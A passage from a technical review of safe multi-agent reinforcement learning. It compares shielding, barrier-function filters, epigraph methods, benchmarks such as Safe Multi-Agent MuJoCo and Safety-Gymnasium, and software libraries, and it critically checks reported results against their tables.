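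A shield can permit more actions if it may assume that other agents obey their own safety rules. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) allows such assumptions if the agents can be ordered so that each relies only on those before it. In a line of cars, for example, each shield could assume that the car in front obeys its safety rule. The first car relies on no other car, so the reasoning is not circular. No such order exists when two vehicles at a crossing rely on each other.

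Adalat and colleagues let agents rely on one another in both directions. A contract assigns each agent a promise, such as "the second vehicle always waits", and the promises together must imply the team's safety rule. The mutual reliance is sound because a program checks all the promises together, never accepting one before checking the others. The program starts with the states in which nobody has broken a promise. It then repeatedly removes any state where it can't give every agent a list of permitted actions such that every combination leads to a remaining state. If the starting state is still there at the end, the agents can keep all their promises, and a theorem guarantees that the team stays safe.

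Contract shields must still ensure that every combination of permitted actions is safe, so at the crossing they too make one vehicle wait. Their advantage is that the team can learn which contract to use. The program assembles a library of safe contracts before training, and a selection rule then tries them and favours those that yield the most reward. The agents change contracts only between episodes, when they can all switch together. If the library contains a contract that permits the best safe deterministic policy, the team can get as much reward as under the best safe policy. But no theorem guarantees that the agents will find that contract or learn that policy.

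In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. The safety rule requires the runner to have a way back until it reaches the goal. Unless the holders promise to stay on their plates, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, because a holder might step off. Once both promise, the runner can go through.

Adalat and colleagues ran six simulated tasks, each with two or three learning agents. In three of them, no ordinary decentralised shield could enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, agents earned more reward with contracts than with ordinary decentralised shields, and nearly as much as with a central shield. Only one of the six rules, on the gap between cars, is about collisions. Others forbid such things as deadlocked trains or failed attempts to collect food.

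The method requires a set of candidate promises and a finite model that includes every transition relevant to the rule. For the car task, the program checked 12,001 contracts and certified 22.

### Barrier functions between pairs of robots

Robots that move continuously have no finite list of states, so engineers often use control barrier functions instead. For two robots of radius *r*, a simple choice is

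h = distance between centres − (2r + ρ),

where ρ is a safety margin. The controller must then satisfy

ḣ + αh ≥ 0,

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The robots may approach each other at a speed of at most αh, which shrinks to zero as they reach the margin. If *h* starts at zero or more, it never becomes negative.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) uses r = 0.15 metres, ρ = 0.2 metres and α = 3 per second for robots that control their velocity directly. With these values, two robots may approach each other at up to 3 metres per second when their centres are 1.5 metres apart, but at only 0.3 metres per second when they are 0.6 metres apart.

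A safety filter applies these conditions to a learned policy. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to every barrier condition,

where *u* stands for the actions of the whole team. The filter therefore changes the proposed actions as little as possible. This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly, but it needs the state and proposed action of every robot, and a condition for every pair. Three robots have 3 pairs and twenty have 190. In tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, the calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 for twenty, a third of the time between control steps.

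The robots can avoid the joint calculation if each takes half of the permitted closing speed, but this can slow them unnecessarily. For example, if one robot follows 0.6 metres behind another that is moving away at 1 metre per second, the joint condition lets the follower move at 1.3 metres per second. The equal split limits it to 0.15 metres per second, because the leader might stop moving away. According to Garg and colleagues, some methods assume that other robots keep a constant velocity or actively avoid collisions, while others assume that they give chase.

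The conditions for different pairs can also conflict. Robots that control their velocity directly can always satisfy every condition by stopping, and Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the filter prevents all collisions during training for such robots. Robots with momentum cannot stop instantly. If one robot is close ahead and another is closing in from behind, braking may satisfy the condition for the robot ahead but violate the one for the robot behind, and the quadratic program may have no solution.

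For robots that control their acceleration, Gadipudi and colleagues therefore let the filter break a condition, with a large penalty for doing so. They recorded no collisions in training with these robots either, but they do not prove that collisions are impossible.

### Learned barrier functions

When a barrier function is too hard to write by hand, a neural network can learn it. Garg and colleagues describe the usual training method, which penalises the network for positive values at unsafe states, for negative values at safe ones, and wherever the barrier condition fails. The training covers only sampled states, so the states in between remain unchecked even when the network incurs no penalty.

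*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains a MAPPO policy without safety limits and then freezes it. A graph network learns to correct each action by imitating a quadratic-program filter, so the robots do not have to solve the program while moving. In the test task, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks without colliding or leaving the area.

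| Method | Return | Violation rate | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety limit | −900 | 31.2% | 84.8% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | −960 | 8.4% | 80.9% |
| Learned barrier function | −938 | 3.3% | 82.9% |
| MACPO | −1,019 | 2.3% | 72.7% |

The abstract states that the method consistently achieves zero violations, but its measured violation rate was 3.3 per cent, higher than MACPO's. It did earn more reward than MACPO. The paper does not give the team size, and it defines the violation rate as one minus the share of landmarks covered, a definition that does not match the figures.

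### The epigraph form

The epigraph form keeps safety and reward apart without a Lagrange multiplier. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, give a general statement of it. Suppose the team wants to maximise J(π) subject to h(π) ≥ 0, where *h* is now the safety margin of a whole policy. The epigraph form introduces a target *z* for the reward and asks for

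the largest *z* such that max over π of min{ h(π), J(π) − z } ≥ 0.

For a given target *z*, the inner problem is to find a policy that maximizes the smaller of the safety margin and the reward minus *z*. The outer problem is to find the highest target that a policy can meet while staying safe. If *J* is a cost instead of a reward, *z* is an upper bound on it, and the outer problem is to find the smallest such bound.

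At the crossing, *h* is 0.10 − *pq* and *J* is *p* + *q*. With a target of 1.1, the pair (1, 0.1) makes both *h* and (*J* − target) zero. With a target of 1.2, the best pair is (1, 0.15), where both are −0.05, so the target is too high. The answer is 1.1, the best reward within the limit.

This reformulation is exact whether or not the feasible set is convex, so it has no duality gap even when agents choose independently. In the example of two robots and two loading bays, where the Lagrangian method never finds a safe policy, it would give the correct answer of 1.25. But the inner problem can still be hard to solve, and a learning algorithm may stop at a local optimum. To rule out every violation, a designer can define *h* as the smallest safety margin during a run.

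Zhang, So and colleagues use a distributed version of this form. *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents that act in continuous time. The networks in this work learn from an equation for how value changes from moment to moment. Collision penalties disrupt this learning by making the value jump. The paper reports that the epigraph form produced smoother value estimates, steadier training and better performance than earlier safe methods on simulated particles and robots.

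Son and colleagues use the same form for exploration instead of collision safety. Their agents seek out new situations only as long as the team's performance does not fall. A sufficient condition for this must hold for every state and action the policy might use, but checking them all is intractable, so the algorithm uses samples. A safety method that approximated its constraint this way would also lose its guarantee.

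### Building a filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues use a central filter during training and remove it afterwards. The deployed robots then act only on what they sense nearby, without communicating.

Simply switching off the filter fails for two reasons. During training, the filter replaces many unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so the policy is never trained on the consequences of the unsafe ones and may overvalue them. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy isn't trained to escape from them. Gadipudi and colleagues address the first problem by training only on the actions the robots carried out. For the second, they generate artificial near-collisions, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to imitate it.

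The next table compares versions of the method with the filter removed. All the policies trained with three agents and four obstacles, then also ran with sixteen agents and two obstacles. Collisions are the percentage of episodes with at least one collision, and goals are the percentage of agents that reached their targets.

| Training method | 3 agents: collisions | 3 agents: goals | 16 agents: collisions | 16 agents: goals |
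|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions and filter imitation | 0.0 | 93.4 | 7.0 | 99.6 |
| Filter imitation only | 0.0 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 92.6 |
| Executed actions only | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Soft actor-critic, a standard RL method | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Most of the safety comes from imitating the filter. In the full method, doubling the weight given to imitation cut collisions among sixteen agents from 7.0 to 1.3 per cent and left the share of goals reached unchanged.

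Across all the training settings, the policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. The abstract describes these as tests with multiple agents, but 600 of them had only one. The other 1,200 had three agents, and their results are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in 400 episodes. Policies that could see the whole scene had collisions in 7 to 8 per cent of episodes with three agents and four obstacles. When the three-agent policies with local sensing were tested in larger teams, they had no collisions with up to eight agents, but 3.3 per cent of episodes had a collision with twenty agents in random layouts.

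The paper also proves a guarantee for policies that run without the filter, provided that the robots control their velocity directly. No two robots collide if every pair's closing speed always stays less than 0.6 metres per second above the filter's limit. For obstacles, the margin is 0.225 metres per second. These margins usefully allow for small errors, but tests cannot confirm that a neural network stays within them in every state.

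A second result bounds the probability of a collision by the policy's average error on the training states, provided that these states represent the ones it encounters later. For one set of five-agent policies, the typical error was 0.05 metres per second. With the largest mismatch between training and deployment that the paper reports, this error gives a bound of about 6 per cent for a single pair at a single step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a whole episode. The evidence for low collision rates is therefore mainly experimental.

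Gadipudi and colleagues also tested the policies without a filter on small Crazyflie quadrotors, which flew a scaled-down, slowed version of the simulated task. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a laptop ran the policies. Sixteen flights had three drones and two had five. Three of the flights used virtual obstacles.

In 17 of the 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones met in a gap in a tight row of obstacles, and the policy steered them towards each other until they touched. The velocity-control proof does not apply to these flights, because the drones used policies trained to control acceleration.

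## Dates, benchmarks and software

Most safe multi-agent methods adapt an earlier single-agent method, so the number of years between the two gives a rough measure of the gap. The table uses the year each work first appeared. An actor-critic method trains a policy alongside a critic, and a world model is a learned simulator in which agents can practise.

| Development | One agent | Several agents | Years apart |
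|---|---|---|---|
| Model with cost limits | 1999, Altman's monograph | 2000, Altman and Shwartz | 1 |
| Actor-critic method with Lagrange multipliers | 2005, Borkar | 2019 | 14 |
| Shielding | 2017 | 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | 4 |
| Trust region with cost limits | 2017, CPO | 2021, MACPO | 4 |
| Simulated robot tasks with costs | 2019, Safety Gym | 2021, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | 2 |
| World model that predicts costs | 2022, LAMBDA | 2026, CA-MAMBA | 4 |

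By these dates, the formal models came one year apart, and most of the algorithms and tests two to four years apart. Comparing different publications would change these intervals. Altman's monograph drew on existing theory, and Ji and colleagues cite a 1983 book by Kallenberg among studies of CMDPs. Counting from that book would make the first interval 17 years. The single-agent shielding paper reached a conference in 2018, and the MACPO paper cites another form of multi-agent shielding from 2019, so the shielding interval could be as short as one year. The interval in the second row falls from 14 years to two if only neural-network versions count, because Ray and colleagues tested one for a single agent in 2019 and MAPPO-Lagrangian followed in 2021.

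Safe MARL had earlier work to build on in 2021. Gu, Kuba and colleagues wrote that year that nobody had proposed a public benchmark for it, but they cite SMARTS, a 2020 driving simulator for several agents that Kushwaha and colleagues list among environments for safe RL. They also cite a 2015 paper on barrier certificates for robot swarms, so control engineers were working on safe teams two years before the learning method CPO appeared.

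Much of the delay in safe multi-agent learning methods came from the late arrival of the ordinary multi-agent methods they build on. CPO appeared in 2017, two years after trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method without safety limits on which it is based. MACPO builds on HATRPO, the first multi-agent trust-region method with a proof that each update raises the team's reward. HATRPO appeared in September 2021, and MACPO followed within weeks, with several of the same authors. Similarly, the ordinary multi-agent version of the MuJoCo robot tasks dates from 2020, only a year before the safe version.

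World models are an exception because the missing part was safety. MAMBA had extended them to teams by 2022, but Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, know of no multi-agent world model that predicted costs before their own CA-MAMBA.

### Counts of methods and tasks

The next table counts entries in three publications that cover both fields.

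| Source | What it counts | One agent | Several agents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2022 review | Rows in the two tables of methods | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The same | Benchmark suites described | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Algorithms that enforce a limit | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| The same | Tasks in the comparison | 46 | 8 | 0 |
| Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026 | Rows in the table of methods | 7 | 5 | 0 |
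| The same | Environments in the table | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ratios vary so much that none of them represents the field. The 2022 review has no multi-agent methods in its tables, although its text discusses seven. In the 2026 survey, the five multi-agent rows cite four papers, because multi-agent shielding appears twice, and the seven single-agent rows cite five. Counting papers therefore makes the two fields look almost equal in size, which is implausible.

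The dates in that table are more informative than the counts. Its single-agent papers all date from 2017 to 2019, and the multi-agent methods date from 2021 to 2025. Kushwaha and colleagues apparently chose landmark papers for single agents and recent work for teams. Their list of environments depends just as much on what they chose to include. Adding the three multi-agent suites they name in the text and Safe-Control-Gym, which they list as a library, would make the count five for one agent, four for several and one for both.

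The count of algorithms by Ji and colleagues is more practical because it covers what a researcher can download and run. Their library, Safe Policy Optimization (SafePO), contains 12 algorithms for one agent and four for several agents. Six of these 16 have no safety limit and serve as baselines, which leaves eight safe algorithms for one agent and two for several agents (MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian).

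### Tasks that divide one robot among several agents

Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which Gu, Kuba and colleagues released with MACPO, uses simulated robots from an earlier multi-agent suite and adds hazards. A label such as "4x2 Ant" means that four agents control two joints each. A companion suite divides robot arms in the same way. The table gives the cost rules and MACPO's thresholds in the main experiments.

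| Task | Number of agents | A step costs 1 if | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2 or 4 | The body is within 1.8 metres of a wall, or the robot topples | 0.2 |
| Many-agent ant, a longer robot | 2, 3 or 6 | The same | 1 |
| Half-cheetah | 2, 3 or 6 | The body is within 9 metres of a moving bomb | 5 |
| Two arms fitting a peg into a hole | 2 or 14 | The peg comes too close to a marked danger area | 30 |

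The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, so a robot that was unsafe at every step would have a discounted total cost of about 100. The thresholds therefore allow between 0.2 and 30 per cent of the worst total. In the walking tasks, the cost depends on the position of the robot's torso, so all the agents controlling one robot receive the same cost at the same time.

The eight multi-agent tasks that Ji and colleagues compared in Safety-Gymnasium are simpler still. The agents again share one body, earn more reward by moving faster, and incur a cost whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit. The total cost per episode may not exceed 25. Safety-Gymnasium also has tasks for one or several agents in which a pair of robot hands throws and catches a ball, but their costs depend only on the angles of joints in a forefinger.

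### Results under a speed limit

Ji and colleagues ran both safe multi-agent algorithms on all eight tasks. Each figure in the table is an average over ten evaluation runs.

| Robot and division | MAPPO, no limit: reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian: reward | MAPPO-Lagrangian: cost | MACPO: reward | MACPO: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 2x4 | 4,260 | 2,423 | 0.0 | 2,169 | 3.4 |
| Ant, 4x2 | 4,309 | 2,171 | 0.0 | 2,172 | 0.2 |
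| Half-cheetah, 2x3 | 5,058 | 1,751 | 0.3 | 2,470 | 32.1 |
| Half-cheetah, 6x1 | 5,062 | 1,439 | 0.6 | 1,831 | 9.3 |
| Hopper, 3x1 | 2,115 | 1,002 | 0.0 | 461 | 25.8 |
| Humanoid, 9 and 8 joints | 975 | 527 | 21.0 | 512 | 32.5 |
| Swimmer, 2x1 | 40 | 28 | 59.7 | −4 | 20.8 |
| Walker, 2x3 | 2,691 | 1,619 | 0.3 | 714 | 30.2 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian met the limit on seven tasks and MACPO on four. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on speed tasks. This is true when costs are averaged across tasks, which gives MACPO a cost of about 19, but not for every individual task. Their main table of multi-agent results also omits the swimmer, the only task on which MAPPO-Lagrangian failed.

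MAPPO-Lagrangian seems too cautious on most of the other tasks. On six tasks its cost was below 1, although the limit was 25, so it may have sacrificed reward unnecessarily. On the half-cheetah with six agents, MACPO stayed within the limit and achieved 27 per cent more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

Safety-Gymnasium includes the same robots under a single controller, which allows a rough comparison of the two fields. Even without a speed limit, MAPPO earned less reward than PPO, its single-agent counterpart, on every robot. It earned 11 per cent as much on the humanoid and 89 per cent as much on the hopper, with the other robots in between. Adding the limit reduced the reward by a similar share for both. On the tasks where it met the limit, PPO-Lagrangian kept 54 per cent of PPO's reward on average, and MAPPO-Lagrangian kept 47 per cent of MAPPO's.

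On these tasks, dividing the robot among several learners usually reduces reward a lot, and adding the safety constraint reduces it only slightly more for a team than for one agent. The comparison has two weaknesses: the algorithms ran with different settings, and the speed limit largely determines how much reward a safe policy can keep, because the robots earn reward for speed. A limit on collisions between agents could give a very different result.

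### Whether joints can stand in for separate agents

Agents that control different joints of one robot face some of the problems of a team. The robot's speed depends on all its legs, so a movement that is safe with one set of partners can be too fast with another, and each agent has to learn while the others are changing. But the agents cannot collide with each other, and because they share one reward and one cost, none gains by leaving the others to slow down. Five of the eight speed tasks have only two agents, and none has more than six. Violations are also reversible, since a robot moving too fast can slow down at the next step.

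Gu, Kuba and colleagues justify the design by citing modular robots, which are built from separate parts, and arms whose joints lose communication with one another. These are real uses, but a single controller could run most robots with a single body. Their peg task is closer to a team of separate machines. In the two-agent version, each agent controls seven joints, presumably one arm, and the danger depends on the positions of both arms.

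Newer studies more often use separate agents, as in Zheng and colleagues' package task. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses groups of agents, including drones in three dimensions, that sense their surroundings with simulated lidar.

Shmueli and Shperberg used StarCraft battles in which each agent controls one unit. The standard StarCraft tasks have no cost, so they defined one as the number of units lost. They combined each task with several cost limits and gave CA-MAMBA, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian the same amount of experience. CA-MAMBA lost fewer units than both others in 23 of 24 combinations and won more battles in 22. But no method met a limit of zero losses, and CA-MAMBA met only five of the 12 looser limits.

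On the same study's speed tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, all three methods ended within the limit, and CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the other two. When Shmueli and Shperberg tightened the limit on one task, CA-MAMBA's Lagrange multiplier rose too slowly to meet it. A step size ten times as large met the limit but reduced the reward. The usual speed limit is thus so easy to meet that it doesn't separate good safe methods from mediocre ones, and preventing losses in battle is still too hard for all of them.

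The newer tests also use different measures of safety, which makes their results hard to compare. The 2026 study with lidar reports the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run, Zheng and colleagues report the share of episodes in which the team reaches its goal without a violation, and Ji and colleagues report the average cost. If each of twenty agents independently stays safe in 99 per cent of runs, the first measure is 99 per cent, but the whole team stays safe in only 82 per cent of runs.

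Testing under ordinary conditions can also make a trained team look safer than it is. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found that deliberate interference can cause serious safety violations with little loss of reward.

### Software

Single-agent researchers have more ready-made software. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark for operations research problems, tested eight safe single-agent algorithms from one library, OmniSafe, on its new tasks. SafePO has two safe multi-agent algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Shmueli and Shperberg took both from SafePO as the constrained baselines for their new multi-agent benchmark in 2026, when the algorithms were five years old.

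With several libraries, researchers can also check one implementation against another. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO's versions of four single-agent algorithms with other people's code and found large differences. On the humanoid speed task, three implementations of CPO earned 71, 36 and 5 per cent of PPO's reward, and all three met the limit. A researcher with only the worst version might have concluded that CPO does not work on this robot. The comparison table includes no multi-agent algorithm.

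MAPPO-Lagrangian could use such a check, because two papers list different settings for it. Gu, Kuba and colleagues list a Lagrangian coefficient of 0.78 and a learning rate of 0.001 for the multiplier. For SafePO, Ji and colleagues list 0.78 as the learning rate and 0.00001 as the multiplier's starting value. If both lists are accurate, the multiplier in SafePO reacts 780 times as strongly to the same violation, but one list may have the wrong labels. Ji and colleagues warn that Lagrangian methods depend heavily on these settings, so two papers that report results for "MAPPO-Lagrangian" may not have tested exactly the same algorithm.

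Yaodong Yang is the corresponding author of both papers, which probably helped keep the code compatible. It also means SafePO is not a fully independent check on the original results.

### Tests outside simulation

Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulated tasks may not transfer to complex, safety-critical applications. Some physical tests of single-agent methods are several years old. In their 2022 review, Gu and colleagues describe OptLayer, a 2018 method that corrects unsafe actions, which its designers ran on a real six-joint industrial arm. Gu and colleagues also write that most RL applications were still simulations that ignored safety.

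In 2021, Gu, Kuba and colleagues left physical tests of MACPO to future work. Du and colleagues have since run safe multi-agent policies on miniature vehicles, and Gadipudi and colleagues have run them on quadrotors, but both were small laboratory demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues write that real-world cooperative systems increasingly use MARL, citing drone swarms, voltage control in power grids and traffic signals. These examples concern MARL in general and do not show that any working grid or road network uses policies trained under safety constraints.
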